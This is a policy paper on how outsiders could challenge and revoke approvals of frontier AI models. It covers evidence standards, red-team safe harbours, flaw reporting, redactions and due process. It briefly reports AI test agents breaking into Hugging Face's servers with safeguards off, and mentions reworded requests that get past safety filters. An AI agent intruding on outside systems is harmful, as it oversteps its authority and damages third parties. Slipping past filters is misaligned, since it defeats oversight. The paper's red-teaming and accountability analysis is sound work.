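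| New evidence | A trick published after registration defeats the unchanged filter | None listed, though "new information" can justify revocation |

Saparning also lists "material incidents". An incident is a good reason to open a case but doesn't settle it, because people can misuse a model that meets every requirement. Outsiders also need to be able to file before an incident. Otherwise the laboratory would have to wait until somebody used the model to make a weapon.

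False filing is the easiest ground to judge, but it covers less than it seems to. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked 500 listed requests. The report may be true even if the model answers the same requests after slight rewording. In a registry without standards, the laboratory challenging the registration would have no case unless the developer had also claimed that the filter works in general. The law could close this gap by requiring developers to report how the filter performs against reworded requests.

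An outside challenge can depend on how a company's filing is worded. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards in models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, and this was its first model to reach that level. The company answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would not confirm whether it was investigating.

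Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Applying the same rule to AI filings would give developers a reason to write clearly, but some would respond by promising less, so the law would also need to set a minimum for what a filing must promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that under SB 53 a company basically adopts a safety plan of its own choice.

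Revocation makes sense for false statements that affected the approval, or that customers would reasonably have relied on. The office can correct minor errors, such as an old address in the file, without revoking the approval.

### A fixed window or any time

A fixed window for filing challenges gives the approval holder certainty and brings all the opponents into one case. Hospitals and banks that build products on a model also benefit from knowing that its approval is settled.

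But nine months is a poor fit for AI. The laboratory would meet the deadline, but someone who found the same weakness in month ten would miss it, even if millions of people still used the model. The wait for a decision is worse. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and was offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners by the end of June. An opposition filed on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released would, at the European office's average speed, have been decided in June 2028.

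Outsiders should therefore be able to file petitions about safety for as long as the model is in use. A short window would suit complaints about formalities, such as a missing signature. US trademark law similarly allows only the more serious grounds after five years. The twice-yearly confirmations that McKernon and colleagues propose would also help, because each would be a new statement that a challenger could prove false.

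The office also needs deadlines. The British timetable adds up to 120 days, so most models would still be in use when a decision came. Rerunning a developer's own test might take a week, while judging whether safeguards are "adequate" could take all 120 days, so a single deadline would be too long for the first or too short for the second.

Developers could escape a ruling by retiring the model. If the next model uses the same filter, the office should finish the case and apply the result to both models, unless the developer shows it has fixed the filter.

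### Who decides whether to open a case

EU trademark law sets almost no threshold for challenging a registration, which makes challenges easy to bring but also lets people like Michael Gleissner force owners to defend their marks needlessly. US trademark expungement requires solid evidence from the start, and in US patent reviews the Patent Office Director can decline to hear even strong challenges.

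An office with a dozen engineers can't examine every challenge, so there is a case for letting someone accountable choose which ones matter. But the American patent office used this discretion so freely that companies largely stopped filing challenges. An AI office would face more political pressure, since a government might want to protect a national champion or punish a company it dislikes.

A written test would make that harder. The office would ask whether the evidence, if the developer didn't answer it, would prove one of the listed grounds. The laboratory's record of requests and answers would pass, and so would the fortieth petition. The office could still take the most dangerous or widely used models first, but it could not refuse a case that passed the test. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which deals with people affected by AI-made decisions, recommends an impartial second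 look and letters that explain each outcome using listed factors. Both would also suit petitioners, and the officials who approved a model should not decide whether to reopen its approval.

Appeals are a harder problem in the United States. A developer that loses its licence can go to federal court because it has a concrete stake. The laboratory usually couldn't, because it would lack such a stake, as Consumer Watchdog did when it lost its appeal over the stem-cell patent. Courts would therefore correct wrong revocations but hardly ever hear challenges to wrong refusals to revoke, so officials who dislike being overruled would have a reason to refuse. Letting petitioners appeal to a separate panel within the agency would fix part of this imbalance.

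### When the developer should have to prove its claim

There is a good argument for making the developer prove its claims, because it has the test records. But nobody can prove a filter unbreakable, since the next attack might succeed however many have failed. A developer that had to prove its filter safe against everything would therefore lose every case.

The burden should therefore pass to the developer only for specific claims it has made, and only after the challenger has produced evidence against them. If the laboratory shows that simple rewording defeats a filter described in the file as effective, the developer would have to produce its tests and explain the difference. The FRONTIER Act already makes a similar shift for auditors whose verified models turn out to be unsafe.

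The Midas dispute shows why it matters who has the burden of proof. OpenAI said that proxy tests had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but Nolan reports that the company had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. If the challenger had to prove autonomy, OpenAI would win because nobody can be sure, but it would probably lose if it had to prove that its exception applied. Putting the burden on OpenAI seems fairer, because it chose a condition it couldn't reliably measure.

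The law also has to say how sure the office must be before it revokes an approval. Let *p* be the probability that the approval is bad, *H* the harm from wrongly keeping it, and *D* the loss from wrongly revoking it. Revocation costs less on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If wrongly revoking an approval and wrongly keeping one are equally harmful, the threshold for revoking is 50%, or "more likely than not". Lawyers often put "clear and convincing" at around 75%, which makes sense only if a wrong revocation is three times as harmful as a wrong approval. For a filter against biological weapons, wrongly keeping the approval is the worse mistake. If it were nine times as harmful, the office should act at 10%. But in nine out of ten cases at that threshold the model would be sound, so the office would need something milder than permanent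 revocation.

### Paying for a case that helps everyone

A fee discourages careless petitions, but it deters people with little money most. Gleissner's companies paid more than €500,000 in filing fees, while a few thousand dollars could keep a graduate student from filing. An AI office could charge a few hundred dollars and refund the money if it opens a case.

Making the loser pay the winner's lawyers would deter weak challenges more strongly. It could also leave a laboratory with a good but uncertain case owing a large company hundreds of thousands of dollars. The European patent rule, under which each side pays its own costs unless one of them behaves badly, is better for public-interest cases.

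A low fee still doesn't pay for the work of preparing a challenge, but rewards could. When a person's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC has long experience with such rewards, and in fiscal 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The awards come from penalties rather than taxes. Outsiders can qualify through their own analysis of a company, which would presumably cover a laboratory's tests.

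If an AI law fined false safety claims at $10,000 a day, the rate the FRONTIER Act sets for false disclosure statements, the fine would reach about $1.5 million after five months. The laboratory's share would be between $150,000 and $450,000. A share near the top of that range would cover a case that cost as much as a typical US patent review through the hearing.

Rewards also attract worthless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed, which requires enough staff to sort them. Critics say the SEC has too few, at 30 to 50. If fines grow daily, somebody who has found a broken filter could also wait for a larger reward. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, and an AI office would need the same power.

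A share of the fine also gives a laboratory no reward for reporting a new trick that defeats an honest developer's filter, because there is no fine, though the public gains as much from learning about it. *Collusion and Collective Action in the Patent System* (Thomas 2001) proposed that the patent office pay people who found relevant earlier publications and charge the bounty to the applicant. An AI office could pay a fixed sum for each proven fault from a fund to which all registered developers contribute. California's utility regulator similarly makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions.

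Public money would still be needed to investigate some models. A bounty hunter will look for faults that are quick to prove, and may never spend six months studying whether a model deceives its users. The office could give a few laboratories multi-year grants for that work and let them choose their targets, so that the government couldn't steer them away from a favoured company.

### Rivals as challengers

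Competitors have the money and skill to test each other's models, so they could bring many of the best cases. Their motives will often be mixed. When OpenAI called in August 2026 for California to tighten its AI law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. Mixed motives are a reason to check a rival's evidence carefully, but the office can do so without judging the motives themselves.

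A bigger worry is that rivals will not challenge each other. Harhoff, von Graevenitz and Wagner (2014), in *Conflict Resolution, Public Goods and Patent Thickets*, studied oppositions at the European Patent Office. In some fields companies own many overlapping patents, so each can retaliate against the others. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between fields) in the density of these overlaps was associated with 22.2% fewer oppositions relative to the average. The drop was sharpest among large companies and those whose patents overlapped most with their competitors'.

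Frontier AI has a similar weakness. Every developer's filter can probably be broken, so a company that challenged its main competitor would expect a challenge in return. Challenging a newcomer with no testing team would be safer. Harhoff and colleagues also found that oppositions were 8.1% more common where patent ownership was one standard deviation more concentrated, presumably because each challenger kept more of the benefit. A few companies dominate frontier AI, so this smaller effect would encourage challenges, but it probably wouldn't outweigh the fear of retaliation.

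Some companies might make explicit deals, in which a developer pays a rival to drop a petition or two developers promise never to file against each other. Barring petitioners from withdrawing, as in US trademark expungement, would remove most of the value of paying them after they file. The law could also make promises not to challenge an approval unenforceable, including any in a model's terms of use, and require companies to file their settlements with the office, as parties to US patent reviews must.

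None of this helps if a company finds a dangerous fault in a competitor's model and takes payment to keep quiet instead of filing a challenge. Thomas worried about this kind of collusion in patents. Rewarding employees who report such deals would make these deals riskier. Beri and Baker point out that the reward must be smaller than the fine, because otherwise the wrongdoer and the informant could plan the offence together and split the profit.

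### Forty petitions in a week

Government offices already face surges like the one in the second case. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a surge in requests to AI. In 87% of them, AI models wrote legally sophisticated text cheaply. Some German social courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters to them ran to more than 4,000 pages. The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused, because it includes only surges already linked to AI.

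The quickest response is to make filing harder. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, filing limits and similar obstacles to stop most surges, but note that such measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A $400 fee would cost whoever sent the forty petitions $16,000, a negligible sum for a rival. A limit on petitions per person would not stop someone filing under forty names unless the office verified identities, and a page limit would shorten the petitions but not reduce their number.

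It would also be wrong to treat AI writing as a sign of bad faith. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints filed in US federal courts by people without lawyers, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. These came disproportionately from first-time filers. The forty petitions might come from one company, or from forty people who read the same news story and asked the same chatbot for help.

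Good writing isn't evidence of a good case either. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied Change.org, which gave users in some countries an AI drafting tool before users in others. In one week of December 2023, a classifier judged 67.9% of petitions from the countries with the tool to be AI-written, against 27.7% in Australia, which didn't have it yet. The study found that the tool didn't change petitions' outcomes.

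The office should therefore sort petitions by their evidence. Petitioners could fill in a form with the model's version, the disputed claim, the exact requests sent to the model, its answers and the number of attempts, and software could then repeat the requests. If an official needed two days to read each free-form petition, the forty would take 80 working days. If the form and the software cut that to an hour each, they would take one week. The office would send thirty-nine petitioners a short refusal saying what was missing and open a case for the fortieth. Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed AI-written consultation responses in batches. In this example, a batch dismissal would reject the good petition with the rest.

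Now suppose that all forty petitions contained enough evidence to open a case, but the filter was sound. If a separate panel heard each petition, and each panel independently had a 90% chance of being right, the probability that at least one would wrongly revoke the approval is 1 − 0.9^40, or more than 98%. With five panels, it would be 41%. Real panels would see similar evidence and make similar mistakes, so the true figures would be lower, but the office should still join petitions about the same fault into one case. The developer would then answer once, and the petitioner with the best evidence could lead.

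Allowing only one case also gives only one chance to catch a bad model, so if the panel wrongly clears the filter, someone with better evidence must be able to bring another. Ofcom may reject a complaint that repeats one it has answered in the past two years, unless circumstances have materially changed. An AI office that copied this rule should treat new test results as a material change. Otherwise a friend of the developer could file a weak petition first and block a strong one for two years.

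American patent estoppel would also be too strict, because a developer could say that a challenger "could have raised" almost any attack on a filter earlier. An AI rule should bar a challenger only from reusing evidence it has already presented. The British limit of one complaint per organisation every six months would also hurt honest challengers, since a laboratory that broke two companies' filters in the same month would have to choose which company to complain about.

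The office should penalise only people who forge records, hide their backers from it or demand money to drop a challenge. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three frivolous claims for whistleblower rewards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. If a dishonest petitioner's evidence is sound, the office should punish the petitioner and continue the case, as the US patent office did with OpenSky. A laboratory that honestly misread its results should face no penalty, since the FRONTIER Act would give developers the same protection for honest mistakes.

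## How a challenger can prove a case against a model

A company that challenges the folding-bicycle patent can prove its case with the old Japanese catalogue, because the patent is public, the catalogue never changes, and the judges can read the same page as the challenger. The laboratory that broke the filter would find its case harder to prove. It needs the developer's filing to know what the developer claimed, the tests behind the filing to know whether the developer was honest, and access to the model to show that the claim is false. The developer controls all three and can change the model while the case is pending.

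### Testing as an ordinary customer

The laboratory can begin testing with a paid account. The model's answers show what the product does for paying customers, which is what the public most needs to know. They don't show whether the fault lies in the model or in separate filtering software, or what the developer knew when it filed.

The developer might reply that the laboratory edited its record. The office can check this against the developer's server logs, which contain the same requests and answers, but companies often delete ordinary customers' logs after about a month. The office should therefore be able to order the developer, on the day a petition arrives, to preserve its logs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the laboratory and the office can each run an identical copy, and the logs matter much less.

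### When the developer gets a different result

A more serious reply is that the developer ran the same requests and the filter worked. Both sides may be telling the truth, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. After they rewrote the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Whoever controls the server can therefore make the answers repeat exactly, but a customer cannot.

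A challenger therefore has to prove a case with rates rather than single answers. Suppose the file lists a filter as blocking 99% of a certain kind of request. The laboratory sends 200 such requests and 30 get through. The developer sends 200 and 20 get through. Even if the true rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the two results hardly conflict. Both are far above the two or so that should get through if the file is right.

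Rare faults are harder to confirm. If a filter fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, a developer that makes 200 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An office should not treat a short rerun without failures as a refutation of the challenger's claim.

The developer may also reply that it has changed the model since. A 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March of that year to 51% in June, though the model's name stayed the same. Many developers now sell dated versions that stay fixed for a while, but they can still alter the surrounding filter without changing the version's name. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep full copies of their audit and assessment reports for at least five years,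 but it doesn't require them to keep the model in working order. A better rule would make them keep the registered version and its filter runnable while a challenge is possible. If a developer deliberately destroyed either one, the office could assume that the laboratory's result was right, as American courts may assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case.

The developer's remaining reply is that the safeguards were different. Developers often test a model with its safeguards off to see the worst it can do. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for that test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The break-in is therefore weak evidence about the filters in OpenAI's products, though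 it would be strong evidence against a claim that the company could contain its models during testing. A laboratory's results can also mislead if it tests a model through another company's app, which may have its own filter or none.

### Incidents and flaw reports

The July break-in also shows that a victim with good logs can prove the harm but may not be able to trace it to a model. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Someone who loses money to a scam that a chatbot helped to write will usually know even less about which model was involved.

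Outsiders who find a fault before it does harm can report it, but the reporting systems collect poor evidence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, with forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields. To reproduce a fault, developers need to know the model's version, whether the person used a website, an app or an API, and where the person was. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A developer could answer a petition based on such a report by saying that nobody knows which product the reporter tested.

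Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight pass reports on to other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same fault. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Their alternative is an open-source form with up to 30 questions, six of them required. It produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once. It is too early to know whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it doesn't yet prepare submissions for regulators. If an AI office accepted the same format, a flaw report could become the core of a petition with little extra work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would sort reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe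 to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model. An office that subscribed to every tag could notice the same fault in several companies' models.

A flaw report also records when the developer was told about a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a false claim in a developer's published report on a model is an offence only if the developer made it knowingly. If a developer received a clear flaw report in March and repeated the claim in June, it would struggle to argue that it did not know the claim was false.

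Some proof is illegal or dangerous to keep. If an image model produces sexual images of children, keeping them as evidence may be a crime, and few of the 12 systems warn people about this. Challengers should describe the fault to the authorities without saving the image. A model's answers about biological weapons can also be dangerous to keep, so an office should receive them through a secure channel and leave them out of the public file.

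### Access with the developer's permission

Developers give some researchers access that customers don't get, such as early versions or a model without its outer filter. With this access, researchers can find out which layer of protection failed. But the developer chooses the researchers and often the subject. OpenAI selects its outside testers from applicants and assigns work at its discretion, and some testers work only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Testers who later wanted to challenge the model might have to break a confidentiality agreement and would probably not be invited back.

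Independent evaluators can usually find out more. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors and IVOs timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes, but it may impose only narrow security rules on IVOs. An IVO's report must describe anything important the IVO couldn't see. A challenger could learn from such a report, for example, that the IVO never tested the filter.

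In Europe, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also promise to give some evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing in good faith. A company may normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. The code is the closest thing to a right of access in force today, but companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

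A developer can object to an evaluator's result by arguing that no customer has the access the evaluator had. The objection is fair if the file claims only that the public product is safe, but not if it claims that the model itself refuses dangerous requests.

### Documents from employees

Outside tests can show that a claim is false, but an internal document may be the only proof that the developer knew. For example, an email from before the filing date in which an engineer reports that the filter failed would show that the false claim was an offence and not an honest mistake. If the developer says that the email described an early version, the office can check by ordering the developer to produce the rest of the correspondence and the test records.

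An employee takes a large risk by coming forward. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not cover someone who gives the same secrets to a university laboratory. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section against retaliation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill describes nine sections, none of which offers that protection. If an office took documents directly from employees and added them to a laboratory's pending case, the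 employees would not have to trust the laboratory.

Talking to evaluators can also be risky for staff. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company denied that the reason was safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The three researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

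### The legal risk of testing

An outsider who tests a filter without permission may break the developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes how leading companies' terms prohibit much independent safety research, exposing researchers to account bans or lawsuits. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue such researchers or close their accounts. It notes that a company can waive only its own civil claims and cannot protect anyone from prosecution.

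HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise in January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some of their terms, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone whether the research was in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice, but nobody is appointed to settle the dispute.

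Companies must opt in to HackerOne's promise for AI, while its older promise for ordinary software is on by default. The AI promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a laboratory that tests a bank's chatbot may need promises from both the bank and the developer of the underlying model.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against hacking. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a model gives dangerous advice may involve no break-in and no security flaw in the usual sense, so it is uncertain whether the policy applies.

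Copyright law is another concern because it forbids breaking digital locks on protected works. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for AI researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the decision a partial success because it confirmed that common testing methods don't break this law. The Copyright Office has since opened its next three-yearly round of exemption reviews.

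Even a disclosure policy that is friendly to researchers could obstruct a petition. Anthropic's policy asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to third parties or the public without notice, though the company says it wants only to coordinate the timing. Read literally, "third parties" could include a regulator. A law that creates a right to challenge should also state that a confidential petition to the office never breaches a developer's terms.

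### What developers may black out

The laboratory can't prove a claim false until it knows what the claim is. Under the July text of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the public would see part of each document:

| Document | What the public sees | Who can see the full text | Formal review of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on a new model | The report with redactions | The Under Secretary | None |
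| Yearly audit of a large developer | A summary and the report with redactions | Unclear, because two clauses conflict over the Under Secretary's copy | None |
| IVO's regular assessment | A summary and the report with redactions, within 30 days | The Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General on request | Yes, within 30 days |
| IVO's supplemental report | Nothing the bill requires | The Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General probably on request | None |

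A developer may redact an assessment to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary, and must describe and justify the redactions in the public version. It may redact its own model reports for similar reasons, but the rule for those reports doesn't limit redactions to what is reasonably necessary.

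The reason for redaction most likely to hurt a challenger is "risk-prevention mechanisms", because a filter is such a mechanism. A developer could redact how the filter works and how it was tested, leaving only the statement that it is effective. The developer has a reasonable argument for hiding the design, which could help an attacker. The model's version, the test date and the numbers of attempts and failures would help an attacker far less, so the law could forbid developers to redact them.

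Only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in may ask for a review of an assessment's redactions. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redactions comply, and may read the full report in private. The laboratory would have to persuade one of these officials that a redaction is too broad without having seen the redacted text. The bill does not state the consequence of a bad redaction, but a developer that kept one would probably breach its duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

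The laboratory also couldn't get the full report through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The bill exempts IVOs' assessment reports, their summaries and the supporting material that reaches the Under Secretary. The exemption doesn't mention the full copies of developers' own reports, but the Act's existing exception for trade secrets would probably cover most of what developers had removed.

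The biggest gap is supplemental reports, which an IVO writes when it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. A challenger would want to know this, but the developer need not publish the supplemental report, so the favourable one could stay on the developer's website for months without a correction.

### Secret evidence and neutral experts

Secret evidence seldom decides whether a patent is valid, but it is routine in infringement suits, where the owner has to prove what happens inside a rival's factory or software. American judges issue protective orders that let the other side's lawyers and approved experts see it but forbid them to use it outside the case. The patent office's board can issue such orders in inter partes reviews too.

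The federal court for northern California, which covers most of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent cases. Under it, a company shows its source code on a computer in a locked room without an internet connection, and the other side may print only limited portions. The company can object to a particular expert before that expert sees the material. Anyone who has seen the company's most sensitive technical secrets may not help draft patents in the same field for two years.

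An AI office could let a petitioner's lawyer and one approved scientist read the unredacted test report in the same way. The scientist would have to accept limits on using what they learned. That would be a serious burden for a working AI safety researcher, so a laboratory might do better to send someone who no longer does research.

Courts can also appoint their own expert. US federal judges may do this and divide the fee between the parties, and in 2009 the Federal Circuit approved such an appointment in a dispute between two chip companies, Monolithic Power Systems and O2 Micro. US judges rarely use this power, partly because a jury may just follow the court's expert. German courts rely more on neutral experts. In a procedure that the Düsseldorf courts developed, an expert inspects the suspected infringer's machine while the patent owner's lawyers watch, and the lawyers may not tell their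 client what they saw. The suspected infringer can object before the court releases the expert's report.

This approach suits the broken filter well. The office could appoint an expert to run the laboratory's requests on the registered version, with the filter as the developer had filed it, and report how many got through in how many attempts. The developer wouldn't have to show the laboratory its filter, and the laboratory wouldn't have to publish its requests. This would also settle most arguments about versions and safeguards, since the office would specify both in advance.

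A neutral expert would be hard to find, because many qualified people work or have worked for a developer, or depend on one for access or fees. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have the skills, but a government that wants a domestic developer to succeed isn't neutral either. The office could let each side strike names from a list, as parties to arbitration often do, and publish the expert's past employers and clients with the result.

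## Suspension, hearings and the effects of revocation

A neutral expert could rerun the laboratory's requests in about a week, but the office might need three more months to hear both sides and rule. During those months, the office must either leave the model on sale with a filter that may not work or suspend it over an accusation that may be wrong.

### Approvals under challenge

The older patent and trademark systems leave a right in force while it is being challenged. Filing an opposition doesn't suspend a European patent, and if the opposition division revokes the patent, the owner keeps it until the appeal is over, which can take two more years. The US patent office cancels claims that failed a review only after the appeals have ended or the time to appeal has run out. It treats trademark registrations the same way, and an appeal at the EU trademark office also keeps a revoked mark on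 the register.

This default suits disputes about money. A wrong cancellation could ruin an owner quickly, whereas courts can undo much of the harm from a patent that wrongly stays in force. A judge can pause an infringement suit until the office has ruled, and once the EPO's revocation is final, the law treats the patent as if it had never existed.

Suspending a model whenever somebody files a petition would be worse than leaving it on sale, even though courts can't undo an attack that a broken filter made possible. Anyone could shut down a competitor for months with an accusation, and someone who sent forty petitions would get a suspension as soon as the petitions arrived.

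US aviation law offers a sensible middle course. If the FAA revokes a pilot's certificate, an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, normally puts the revocation on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the revocation applies at once. The pilot then has two days to ask the board to review that declaration. The board has five days to rule on that request and 60 to decide the whole appeal. An AI office could leave approvals in force during appeals by default but keep the power to revoke them immediately, as long as an independent body reviewed each use of that power within days.

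### What American law requires before a licence goes

*Bell v. Burson* (1971), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a Georgia clergyman who drove to three rural communities for work. A child had ridden her bicycle into the side of his car. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they deposited enough money to cover the claim, and a state court held that fault was irrelevant. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a licence, once issued, "may become essential in the pursuit of a livelihood". Before suspending a licence, Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable.

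The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments, supplied the test that courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes, and when. A judge weighs:

- the private interest that the government's action would affect
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

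The Court concluded that the government could stop the payments before a full hearing. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a driving licence in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). Illinois revoked the licence of any driver it had suspended three times in ten years, and offered a hearing only afterwards. A truck driver argued that the hearing should come first, and lost. The Court thought a mistake unlikely, because the revocation followed almost automatically from speeding convictions that the driver didn't dispute. It also feared that drivers would routinely ask for hearings if doing so delayed revocation. Its most important reason was safety, since Illinois was trying to get dangerous drivers off the road, while Georgia had only wanted to secure payment of a possible debt.

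Under the U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*, a federal agency that wants to withdraw a licence must first tell the holder in writing which facts may justify this, and give it a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The Act's definition of a licence includes registrations, certificates and other approvals, so the rule would cover a federal AI registry unless Congress wrote a different rule for it.

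The Act also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while a timely renewal application is pending, so a slow office could leave a doubtful licence in force for months after its printed end date. This weakens a popular idea for avoiding hearings, which is to let licences expire. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that a licence without an end date gives its holder an indefinite claim to it, and suggest that AI licences should lapse unless the developer renews them in time.

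### The three factors and the broken filter

The developer stands to lose money, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a month. In the truck driver's case the Court ranked a driving licence below welfare payments, which people may need to eat, and a large company's income from one model would probably rank no higher. A small developer with a single product has a stronger argument. The Court also recognised that a driver who wins later isn't "made entirely whole", and the same is true of a developer whose customers have left.

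The risk of error is much greater than it was in Illinois, where the state relied on convictions that courts had already decided. The office starts with only the laboratory's record, but a neutral expert could rerun the test and provide independent evidence within a week. If the file says the filter blocks 99% of certain requests and the expert finds that 27 out of 200 get through, a long hearing about whether the filter meets its claim would add little. A hearing would be more useful if the dispute were about whether the safeguards are "adequate" or whether the developer lied.

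The Court also praised Illinois for replacing a vague standard with a table of points, which gave drivers clearer warning and treated them more equally. An AI rule that set a maximum failure rate would have the same advantages. Saparning would suspend an approval automatically when a system's score falls below the legal threshold. This resembles the Illinois scheme, except that no court has checked the figures behind the score. A fault in the monitoring software could take a sound model off the market, so the developer would need a hearing within days.

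The government's interest in stopping help with biological weapons is at least as strong as its interest in road safety. Together, the three factors probably require the office to send the developer the evidence and the expert's result, give it a short time to reply or repair the filter, and hold a hearing before revoking the approval permanently. Mark and Scher read *Bell* similarly, but are unsure how far it applies when a licence depends on something other than legal fault.

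In an urgent case the office could act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Mark and Scher note that American courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and expect them to allow the same for a dangerous model if the government can show that an emergency is imminent. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended the licences of drivers who refused a breath test and allowed a hearing only afterwards. Even without an emergency, a developer that lied about its filter would lose its statutory right to a chance to comply, because that right does not cover wilful violations.

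European law is similar. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to a hearing before an EU institution takes a measure that would harm them individually. The AI Act borrows more detailed rules from a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Before restricting or withdrawing a product, an authority must give the company at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The same rules apply when the Commission acts against developers of general-purpose models.

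In EU competition cases, the Commission must tell complainants why it intends to reject their complaint and let them reply in writing. The AI Act has no such rule for complaints about models, and adding one would take little effort.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill creates no approval of models that could be revoked, but these orders would have the same practical effect as revocation while they lasted.

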